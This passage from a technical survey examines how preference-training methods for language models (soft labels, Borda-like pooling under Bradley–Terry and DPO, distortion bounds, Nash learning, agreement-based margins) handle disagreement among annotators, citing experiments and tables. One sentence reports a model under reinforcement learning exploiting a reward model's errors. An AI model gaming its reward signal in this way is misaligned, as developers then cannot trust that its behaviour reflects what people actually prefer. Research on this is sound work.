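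Wang and colleagues get soft labels from reward models instead. They trained ten on the same human comparisons in different orders, averaged their reward gaps for each pair, and converted this average, which they call "preference strength", into a probability. Preference strength was 9.16 for a pair in which one response refused to give a singer's home address and the other offered to, and almost zero for a pair of similar questions about a user's running plans.

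In about a quarter of the training pairs, the average was negative, so the models on average scored the response the annotator had rejected higher than the one the annotator had chosen. Some of these labels look like mistakes. One annotator, for example, chose "That's a tough one" over a detailed answer about how to study. But models trained mostly on majority tastes would also give a negative score to a sincere minority preference. *RE-PO* (2025) has a similar problem, because its soft labels are estimates of how likely each recorded label is to be correct.

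### Early results with AI judges

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* tested its method in 2024 by training a smaller Google model, PaLM 2-XS, on labels from PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L then compared the trained model's responses with those of larger models. The table shows how often the trained model won.

| Task and opponent | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO, soft labels | Geometric averaging, soft labels |
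|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Helpful conversation, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Reddit summaries, against PaLM 2-L | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Conservative DPO did badly on the plans even though on average it was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans the judge preferred. The researchers explain this with a simulation in which much of the training data came from a low-reward region. Training with the conservative loss produced accurate reward gaps, but these were too small to move the model away from the most common responses. Larger gaps worked better because they moved the model further. In the simulation, a lower β would also have done this, so the result doesn't show that accurate gaps are harmful in themselves.

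The experiments show that the choice of loss can matter more than the choice between hard and soft labels. They provide little evidence about human disagreement because the same AI model supplied the labels and judged the results. The researchers left tests with human votes to future work.

### Newer tests with human votes

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on human vote shares with soft cross-entropy, and on majority labels for comparison. They tested both kinds of model on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clearly better answer, and on PPE-P, which contains people's preferences between chatbot responses. The Brier score in the table is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

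| Training data and test | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Brier score, soft labels | Brier score, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Neither kind of label always produced the more accurate model. Models trained on soft labels gave better probabilities in three of the four comparisons, but on PPE-P, only the soft-label model trained on MultiPref did better than always predicting 50%.

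The researchers then used the MultiPref reward models to improve a small language model, and a larger reward model scored the results. When the language model generated several answers and a MultiPref reward model picked the best, majority and soft labels performed similarly. But during reinforcement learning, the language model trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse, because it learned to exploit the reward model's errors. Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and soft labels made those gaps smaller. A stronger penalty might have had a similar effect, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the information in the votes.

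*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier research on soft labels for not comparing them systematically with label smoothing, which also makes a model less confident but requires no extra votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh included smoothing as a baseline in tests on CIFAR10H, the image dataset with about 51 human judgments per image. They measured cross-entropy against the full set of human answers, where lower is better. Majority labels scored 0.728, smoothed labels 0.626 and soft labels 0.510. Smoothing alone achieved nearly half of the improvement over majority labels, and the human votes accounted for the rest.

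Their experiments also compared soft labels with drawing a new vote for each image on every pass through the data. With full vote distributions, the two methods performed about equally well, which is consistent with the proof. With only five votes per image, drawing votes did slightly better, scoring 0.560 compared with 0.586 (lower is better), perhaps because the extra randomness kept the model from fitting an unreliable share too closely. In a separate test, drawing a new vote on every pass scored 0.503, but keeping each drawn vote for 50 passes worsened the score to 0.669. Training repeatedly on a preference dataset with one fixed vote per pair could cause the same problem.

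Adding information about degree may also help. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise emotions in text. With all annotators included, plain vote shares lowered the macro-F1 score, a measure of correct classification, from 0.616 to 0.589, but reduced the error in predicting the votes from 0.681 to 0.577. Soft labels that also reflected each emotion's intensity did better than plain vote shares on both measures. However, the intensity of an emotion in a text differs from strength of preference, and training on graded preferences needs different losses.

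### All ratings, averages or majorities

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared several ways of handling disagreement when training chatbots. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses on a five-point scale for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

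The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into pairs of accepted and rejected responses and used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1. In a check on 50 responses, its scores agreed with those of two human experts 85% of the time. The table shows the average change in score compared with the same models before DPO.

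| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating separately | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response, rounded | −0.229 |
| Most common rating for each response | −0.158 |
| One person's rating for each response | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Using every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than using only the most common one. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging also removes disagreement, and it worked almost as well as using every rating. Using one person's rating for each item preserves disagreement across the dataset, yet it worked much worse.

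A more likely explanation is that the datasets contained different amounts of information. Using every rating gave the models about three times as many judgments as using one per response, while only about 260 responses had unanimous ratings. The average uses all the ratings of a response, but the most common rating often leaves some out. When no rating was most common, as with 1, 3 and 4, the researchers picked one at random. A majority vote between two responses loses less information, so the 53% figure probably doesn't apply to ordinary preference data.

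The researchers also converted the same ratings to coarser scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The two-point version left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail. Every version used hard labels rather than a soft loss, so DPO treated a one-point difference in ratings the same as a four-point difference.

A larger fall in toxicity also doesn't mean that a model represents its raters better. Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and models trained on women's ratings produced responses that scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's ratings did. A method that followed only the strictest raters might reduce toxicity further, but it would ignore everyone who found the responses acceptable.

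## Which voting rule does pooled training follow?

When a developer fits one Bradley–Terry model to many people's pooled votes, the scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that measures how often each response beats the others. A response that most people mildly prefer can therefore outrank one with higher average utility.

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. No voting rule has every property people might want, so researchers compare rules by their properties, such as whether they respect majorities. In preference training, the annotators are the voters and the possible responses to a prompt are the candidates. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that a training loss acts as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

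Under Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. A candidate's total is therefore the number of times it wins when every voter compares every pair. A chatbot response's Borda count is its average vote share against the other responses.

### The Borda theorem

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited votes, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Under these assumptions, response A scores higher than response B exactly when A has the higher Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves the same for the scores implied by DPO. The underlying mathematics is much older, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace its central equation to the mathematician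 Ernst Zermelo in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

The proof uses the push that each pair exerts on the reward gap under cross-entropy. A response belongs to many pairs, and at the best fit their pushes on its score must cancel. For every response, therefore,

average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side is the average of the logistic function of *a* − *c*, where *a* is the response's own score and *c* runs over the scores of all the responses. (Comparing a response with itself counts as a tie on both sides, which doesn't affect the order.) This average is the same function of *a* for every response and increases with *a*, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

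Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which nobody ever makes a mistake:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 25% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's average win rate above A's, so the reward model ranks B first.

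Hard majority labels would put A first. According to Halpern and colleagues, replacing each vote share with the majority's choice before training produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none. The choice between vote shares and majority labels therefore determines the voting rule as well as how much information is kept.

The theorem holds only approximately in real training, because a reward model's shared weights prevent each score from being set independently. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) also warns that the two rankings may differ if some pairs appear more often than others.

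### When the ranking matches average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a condition under which Borda count and average utility rank responses in the same order. We can write each person's utility for a response as the average utility for that response plus a personal deviation. The rankings match if the deviations for different responses are independent draws from one distribution, such as the same bell curve. People may then disagree about every response, but the spread and pattern of disagreement must be the same for each one. Even then, the theorem guarantees only the order of the scores, and the reward gaps may not be proportional to the differences in average utility.

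Responses that divide people more than others do, such as the joke in the earlier example, violate this condition.

They also show that if people choose without noise, a response's Borda count is its average percentile across each person's ranking. Someone who finds a joke insulting ranks it last, and finding it even more insulting can't lower it further. Strength of feeling matters only indirectly, because a response that someone loves may have more responses below it.

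The researchers illustrate the risk with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and seriously harms students who need the money. But the researchers also warn that a system that gives full weight to extreme preferences could serve whoever has the most extreme ones.

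### Three tastes in summary length

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which pooled training favours a compromise with the lowest average utility. Three groups of equal size judge summaries of different lengths and choose with standard logistic noise.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
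| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |

When people compare medium summaries with short ones, two of the groups prefer medium by 1 and choose it 73% of the time. The group that loves short summaries prefers short by 3 and chooses medium 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, so medium wins. Medium beats long by the same margin, and short and long tie.

Medium wins because the logistic curve flattens out. A preference of 1 moves a group's vote 23 percentage points away from an even split, but a preference of 3 moves it only 45 points, not three times as far (69 points). The two mild preferences therefore contribute 46 points together and narrowly outweigh the strong one, even though their combined utility is only 2, compared with 3. Vote shares still reflect some differences in strength because people's choices are noisy. If nobody made mistakes, every preference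 would count the same, and medium would win by 67 to 33.

The fitted reward gap in favour of medium is only 0.013, but it still changes the model's behaviour. If the starting model writes each length equally often and the penalty coefficient β is 0.1, the model would write medium summaries 36% of the time after DPO. If it were instead trained on average utility with the same β, it would write them about 2% of the time.

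Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours breadth of support over depth, and that critics see a bias towards bland answers. Whether medium is the wrong answer here depends on the developer's goal. Medium disappoints two groups, but it is the only length that leaves nobody with a utility of zero.

### Which responses were compared

A response's Borda count also depends on its opponents. If some responses appear in comparisons more often than others, wins against them count for more.

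*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that a small change in how often each response is sampled can change which one DPO ranks first. Two equally large groups judge responses A, B and C. One group's utilities are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average utility, at 5, compared with 4.5 for A and 4 for C. B also beats A, with 50.2% of the votes. But A beats C 57% of the time, while B beats C only 52%. If C makes up 2% of the sampled responses and A and B share the rest equally, DPO ranks B first. If C makes up 4%, DPO ranks A first because of A's larger margin over C, even though both groups' preferences are the same as before. Collecting more votes would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

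To see how often this could happen with real opinions, the researchers analysed 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each political group liked each answer, then varied how often each answer would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer could change for 136. In half of the 306 cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling between answers was enough to change the ranking. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, Borda count put the third of four answers first, although every group ranked it second or third. Average utility favoured "not at all likely". These utilities come from a model of how people choose, so the study shows that Borda rankings can be fragile for realistic patterns of opinion, but not how often this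 affects chatbots.

Language models make the problem more likely, because they often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues warn that adding near-duplicates to the comparisons can change the scores of the other responses. The ranking then depends partly on how many paraphrases of each answer the model happened to produce.

### Why anonymous votes can't reveal average utility

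A different loss would not solve the problem if it used the same anonymous votes. Suppose 10% of people prefer A by 10 and 90% prefer B by 0.22, and everyone votes with logistic noise. The votes split evenly, but average utility is 0.8 higher for A. If we swap the names of the two responses, the votes still split evenly, but average utility is 0.8 higher for B. A method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both populations, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

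*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that this holds for any continuous relationship between utility and choice. Its proof replaces most of the population with people who are indifferent between the options and scales up everyone else's utilities to keep the average the same. The votes then become almost indistinguishable from coin tosses, so an algorithm that worked for every population would have to find the right ranking from almost random votes.

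The paper then shows what a developer can gain by knowing which labels came from the same person. DPO in effect treats a divided population as one average person. In the summary example, an average person would prefer short to medium by 1/3 and choose medium 42% of the time, but the real population chooses it 50.3% of the time. The paper's correction accounts for the variation between people:

vote share ≈ σ(*m*) + ½ · σ″(*m*) · *V*

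Here σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, *m* is the average difference in utility, and *V* is the variance of that difference across people. For medium against short, *m* is −1/3 and *V* is 3.56, so the formula gives 48.9%, which is much closer to the real share.

*V* can be estimated from two labels per person, but not from anonymous votes. The researchers train a second model to predict how likely one person is to make two particular choices. From these predictions they get the variance in people's choice probabilities, which repeated questions also measure, and they use the slope of the logistic curve to convert it into units of utility. The two labels can be about different prompts if the second model generalises well enough.

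In a simulation with three groups, ordinary DPO favoured the middle group's preferred responses, while the corrected version favoured those of the other two groups, which had higher average utility. Increasing the correction beyond the theoretically recommended strength brought the result even closer to the optimum. The correction formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as people's preferences diverge.

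### The limit on direct methods

With one vote from every group on each pair, a developer can recover average utility exactly, but only by using the pairs on which all the groups agree. If each group chooses with logistic noise, then

P(all choose A) / P(all choose B) = exp(sum of the groups' utility differences)

In the summary example, the groups' differences between short and medium are −1, 3 and −1, which sum to 1. Representatives of the three groups all choose short 6.9% of the time and all choose medium 2.5% of the time, a ratio of exp(1), or about 2.7. The unanimous votes therefore correctly favour short, although the pooled votes favour medium.

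However, this method discards the other 91% of comparisons, on which the representatives disagree. The paper proves that direct methods like DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three groups, any direct loss that reliably finds the model with the best average utility must ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. To use all the data, a developer can train a reward model for each group, average the models' scores and use the averages to relabel the comparisons.

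The researchers also tested the unanimous-vote method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled votes agreed with average utility on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous votes agreed on 93.9%. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But the researchers redrew the votes on each pair until all three groups agreed, and the comparison doesn't account for the discarded votes. The method also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy. If one group chooses more consistently than another, the scale confound returns, and that group counts for more.

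### Distortion

Social choice theorists call the loss from using votes instead of utilities *distortion*. It is the best option's average utility divided by that of the option the voting rule picks, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means the rule may achieve only half of the highest possible average utility.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for preference training. They put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by *k*. A higher *k* means more consistent choices. If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

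(*k*/2) · (1 + exp(−*k*)) / (1 − exp(−*k*))

They prove that standard RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the starting model has a distortion of at most the square of this number. For large *k*, the distortion is at least about *k*, which is twice the best possible guarantee.

| Chance of choosing the worst response over the best | *k* | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for standard RLHF |
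|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent, because the noise in their choices is what carries information about strength.

The lower limit comes from a population much like the 10% and 90% groups above. A small minority gives one response a utility of 1 and the others 0. Everyone else gives that response 0 and the others a tiny positive utility. With the right group sizes, the votes on every pair split evenly, so no one can tell from the votes which response the minority prefers. This is possible because small differences in utility lie on the steepest part of the logistic curve, where they have the most influence per unit of utility. When *k* is 4.6, the minority's preferred response has 2.34 times the average utility of the others.

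Adding the usual penalty can make standard RLHF much worse. Suppose most people love response C, find A slightly useful and find B useless, while a tiny minority loves only B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the minority's votes can help B win slightly more of them than A and so get a higher score. That does no harm if the model can learn to write C, but if the starting model almost never writes C and the penalty keeps it from changing much, training will favour B over A. In examples like this, distortion grows exponentially with *k*. These examples require the dataset's responses to be very different from those the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

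Distortion can arise even when people agree. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) treats prompts as voters and the model's problem-solving strategies as candidates. A model can't always tell in advance which strategy a prompt needs. Checking every step, for example, may make most answers slightly worse and a few much better. Most comparisons would then favor not checking, even if checking helped on average. The researchers prove that, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies.

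### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It replaces the reward model with a model that takes two responses and predicts how likely one is to be preferred to the other. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines this as the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers that response, which is the expected vote share. Training then looks for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted model.

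Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower limit in the table, whichever pairs the dataset contains and however strong the penalty is. This is because a model trained this way at least ties with the permitted model that has the highest average utility. When *k* is 4.6, a permitted model with more than 2.34 times the trained model's average utility would win more than half the votes against it, so no such model can exist.

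This is a guarantee about the worst case, and Nash learning still doesn't measure strength of preference. In the summary example, medium beats both short and long, so without a penalty a model trained with Nash learning would always write medium summaries. Their average utility is three quarters that of short or long summaries.

Losses may be smaller in practice. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees and used other ratings to measure average utility. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that did worst, relative to the best single choice for that group. A method that gave different groups different coffees reduced this to 1.08, but it has to know which groups each person belongs to.

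Nash learning is also harder to run because it trains a model against an opponent that adapts to it, while RLHF only has to raise a score. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports that one version of Nash learning won 59.8% of comparisons with an RLHF-trained model on a summarisation task.

### The case for majority rules

Some researchers defend Nash learning without appealing to average utility. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that Nash learning follows a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery gives each option a probability, as a language model does with its responses. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it, on average, in a majority vote. If one option beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it.

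They object to Borda count because it can overrule a majority. Suppose two people rank red first, green second and blue last, while three people rank blue first, red second and green last. Red wins 7 pairwise votes, blue 6 and green 2, so red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people put blue first. If we remove green, which nobody put first, blue beats red by 3 to 2.

Borda count also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If two of blue's three supporters falsely ranked green above red, red would drop to 5 wins and blue would come first.

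Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced the majority problem with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model that they trained to name a favourite colour. They generated 2,048 comparisons from simulated people with these rankings. The model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered red when green was an option and blue when it wasn't. The model trained with a version of Nash learning answered blue in both cases. The researchers then simulated three people whose preferences formed a cycle, so that no colour beat both of the others. The RLHF model settled on one colour arbitrarily, while the Nash learning model gave each colour about a third of the time. The experiment used one prompt and three possible answers, so it confirms the theory but doesn't show how much the choice of rule matters for a real chatbot.

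Red could still have the higher average utility if the two people who rank blue last detest it and blue's supporters only slightly prefer it. A defender of majority rule can reply that maximal lotteries aren't meant to measure strength of preference. They need only comparisons, not a common scale for different people's utilities, and adding near-copies of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities. These are good reasons to use maximal lotteries if the goal is to respect majorities, but they don't justify reading the resulting probabilities as strength of preference.

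A developer can choose the voting rule after collecting votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a model that predicts vote shares contains enough information to apply either Borda count or the Copeland rule. Maximal lotteries can also be computed from vote shares. But vote shares aren't enough to rank responses by how many people put them first, or by average utility.

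## Can annotator agreement stand in for strength of preference?

Agreement between annotators helps developers train better reward models, but nobody has shown that it measures how strongly people prefer a response. Some methods use agreement as a measure of strength because many datasets don't record strength directly. A simpler possible explanation for their results is that labels are more reliable when annotators agree on them.

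### Margins based on agreement

A margin is the lead that the winning response's score should have over the loser's. Earlier work at Meta based the margin on how much better individual annotators said the winner was. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, based it on agreement instead. If *k* of *n* votes go to response A, then

margin = |*k* − *n*/2| / (*n*/2)

The margin is 1 for a unanimous panel, 0.2 for a six-to-four vote and 0 for an even split. It enters the training loss as

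loss = −log σ(*d* − margin)

where *d* is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner and σ is the logistic function. When the gap is zero, this loss pushes it up by 0.73 for a unanimous pair, 0.55 for a six-to-four pair and 0.50 for an even split. An evenly divided panel therefore still teaches the model to prefer the recorded winner, whereas geometric averaging would ignore the pair.

Padmakumar and colleagues describe the margin as a "cardinal measure of the strength of preference of the group". This is correct only if individual strength of preference is the same for every person and every pair. Suppose a proportion *p* of people prefer A by an amount *s*, and everyone else prefers B by the same amount. The average difference in utility is then *ps* − (1 − *p*)*s* = *s*(2*p* − 1), and its size is *s* times the margin, so margins can be compared between pairs only if *s* is the same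 for each pair. The earlier panels on the technical term and the joke both have a margin of 0.2, although average utility favours A in one and B in the other.

Padmakumar and colleagues used one language model, Llama-3 70B, to produce the votes instead of a group of people. It judged each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers to imitate a varied panel. The researchers then tested the reward model on 150 pairs, 25 from each of six datasets. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the table shows how their average estimate correlated with the reward model's predictions.

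| Test data | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.677 | 0.637 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| OpenAI summaries | 0.468 | 0.585 |
| InstructGPT-J | 0.573 | 0.544 |
| PRISM | 0.472 | 0.658 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.248 | 0.277 |

The correlation rose on three datasets, fell on two and stayed the same on one. The samples are small, and with 25 pairs, a correlation of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.73. The average prediction error leads to a different conclusion for some datasets, since the margin reduced the error on WebGPT and increased it on UltraFeedback.

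The test also did not measure strength of preference, because the annotators estimated vote shares. The margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626 on prompts with several correct answers, but made almost no difference on prompts with a single correct answer (0.802 and 0.799). It may therefore have helped the model predict how people would divide, but not how much they cared.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

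*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption. Its method needs a signal that puts comparisons in order of strength, but the signal doesn't have to show how much stronger one preference is than another. The method has four steps:

1. Group comparisons for which the signal has a similar meaning, such as those made by the same annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest.
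3. Add an imaginary comparison with a reward gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to give gaps that make this ranking probable.

For two comparisons with gaps *d*₁ and *d*₂, where the first has the stronger signal, the probability of the ranking is

exp(*d*₁)/(exp(*d*₁) + exp(*d*₂) + 1) × exp(*d*₂)/(exp(*d*₂) + 1)

The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary comparison, because exp(0) = 1. If the gap is 2 for the comparison with the stronger signal and 0.5 for the other, the probability is 0.46. If the gaps are swapped, it is 0.14, so training favours the larger gap for the comparison with the stronger signal. With only one comparison in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

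The ranking method can learn strength of preference when its signal reflects that strength. In one simulation, the researchers generated response times that tended to be shorter when the difference in utility was larger. The correlation between the true and learned sizes of the differences was 0.53 with ordinary Bradley–Terry training and 0.68 with the ranking method. Real annotators' utilities are unknown, so the researchers couldn't check this on human data. They suggest replacing the unknown utilities with scores from a Bradley–Terry model trained on a larger dataset, but those scores would also come from choices and have the same limitations.

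### Results on MultiPref

The researchers tested three signals on MultiPref: agreement among the four annotators, one annotator's stated strength ("clear" or "slight"), and the time that annotator took. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 30 times, with a different random split of the data each time. In every version, one randomly chosen annotator determined the winner of each pair. The table shows average scores on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2.

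| Signal used for ranking | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 78.4% | 52.6% |
| Agreement | 80.0% | 55.6% |
| Stated strength | 79.2% | 53.2% |
| Response time | 74.0% | 47.2% |
| Random order | 76.3% | 47.7% |

Agreement raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 percentage points and matched the baseline with about 30% fewer pairs. Stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.414). Response time did no better than a random order, perhaps because the recorded time included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions.

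Using agreement scores requires 30% fewer pairs but more human work, because each score takes four judgments while the baseline uses one per pair. Collecting four judgments on 70% of the pairs takes 2.8 times as many judgments as collecting one on every pair. The saving in pairs matters to a developer who already has the extra votes, or who finds it harder to get new prompts than new judgments.

The test of agreement against stated strength was also uneven. Agreement combined four people's judgments, while stated strength came from one person and had only two levels. About a third of the comparisons couldn't be matched with one of a different strength, so the model learned from them in the ordinary way. The small gain therefore doesn't show that people are bad at reporting how strongly they feel.

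In fact, the agreement score itself includes stated strength. It is the size of

[(clear votes for A − clear votes for B) + 0.5 × (slight votes for A − slight votes for B)] / 4

Four slight preferences for A give the same score, 0.5, as three clear preferences for A and one for B. The researchers also tried counting a slight preference as 0.25 or 0.75 of a clear one and got similar results. They don't report a version that counts slight and clear preferences equally, which would have tested agreement alone.

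Using the same scores as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss raised the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points (*p* = 0.314), so the benefit depended on the ranking loss as well as the extra judgments.

### What better accuracy proves

Ranking by agreement scored 7.9 points higher on RewardBench 2 than ranking at random, so agreement contains useful information. But this information could be about the reliability of the labels rather than strength of preference.

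Ranking by agreement could improve accuracy even if everyone's preferences were equally strong on every pair and annotators disagreed only because some pairs were harder to judge. When all four annotators choose A, the one vote used in training always matches the majority, but when they split three to one, it contradicts the majority a quarter of the time. Training the model to produce larger gaps on unanimous pairs makes it rely more on labels that are less likely to be mistakes.

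A model can do well on MultiPref's test pairs by predicting the consensus, because their labels are majority votes. On RewardBench 2, the gains came mainly from safety, mathematics and a category called Ties, where several answers can be equally good. A mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, so a reward model can get better at choosing the right one without learning how strongly people prefer it.

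Some of the improvement on MultiPref's own test pairs may come from less overfitting. The baseline scored 70.9% after three passes through the training data but 74.2% after two, and even a random ranking raised the three-pass score to 72.2%. With half the training data, ranking by agreement reached 75.4%, only about one point above the two-pass baseline on the same amount of data.

One experiment tested part of the reliability explanation by changing the signal so that a label contradicting the average opinion ranked low, even if the other annotators agreed. If reliability were all that mattered, this should have helped on both tests. It improved accuracy on MultiPref but lowered the RewardBench 2 score. Both effects were small, and the new signal rarely differed from the original, so the experiment doesn't settle the question.

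Reliability alone can also justify favouring pairs with large reward gaps. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) call the average probability of choosing the better response "preference intensity", but their mathematical argument is about sampling error. With only one vote per pair, the training loss is closer to its value under unlimited votes when nearly everyone would choose the same response. To check their reward gaps, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps, and on more than half of those in the fifth with the largest. The gaps therefore predicted whether GPT-4 would repeat a judgment, which is different from how much the preference matters.

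### What would count as evidence

Researchers could test this proxy directly by checking whether the same person feels more strongly about pairs on which other people agree. They would need to measure each person's strength of preference separately from the votes, for example by asking how much they would pay for the response they prefer, and compare it with the level of agreement among everyone else. Comparing pairs within one person's answers matters because people use words like "much better" differently. The test should also include people judging evenly split pairs and people who disagree with the majority. If agreement is a good proxy, both groups should usually have weak preferences.

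No study appears to have tested this for AI responses. Khorasani and colleagues found that strong preferences predict agreement, but they compared different people and left out pairs where at least two people chose each option. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* linked strength to whether people repeated their own choices, which doesn't show whether others would agree. In many MultiPref pairs, annotators on both sides had strong preferences, which is evidence against using agreement as a proxy for strength, at least for those pairs.

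MultiPref could support a first version of the test, because it records who made each judgment and whether the preference was clear or slight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), which used the dataset for another purpose, identified 80 annotators with at least 60 judgments each. Its main weakness for this test is that each pair has only three other annotators, too few to measure agreement precisely. PRISM and HelpSteer2 are less suitable. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that no two people in PRISM rated the same item, and that the released HelpSteer2 scores don't identify the annotators.

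The nearest evidence comes from psychology. Koriat (2013), in *Confidence in Personal Preferences*, asked 41 students to choose between everyday options, such as jogging or swimming, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They answered the same 60 questions five times over two sessions a week apart. The students were more confident in choices that most others shared. Koriat, Undorf and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions*, summarise similar experiments and report that the same person also tends to be more confident when choosing what the majority chooses.

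Koriat explains this by supposing that people think of a few considerations each time they choose. If people share most of these considerations, and nearly all of the considerations favour jogging, most people will choose jogging and feel sure about it. If people draw on different considerations, agreement should be less closely related to any one person's confidence. For personal preferences, confidence was indeed much more closely related to a person's own consistency (effect size 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to agreement with others (0.14).

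This is some support for a link within persons, but a weak one, and confidence, like consistency, isn't strength of preference.

### When agreement is a reasonable proxy

Agreement is most useful as a proxy for strength of preference when annotators share a standard, can all apply it, and compare responses that differ only in how well they meet it. For example, they might compare summaries of similar articles, where the summaries differ only in how many factual errors they contain. If the pairs are otherwise about equally easy to judge, more agreement probably means a bigger difference in quality. Even then, the order of the differences is more reliable than their sizes, which favours a ranking method over a fixed margin.

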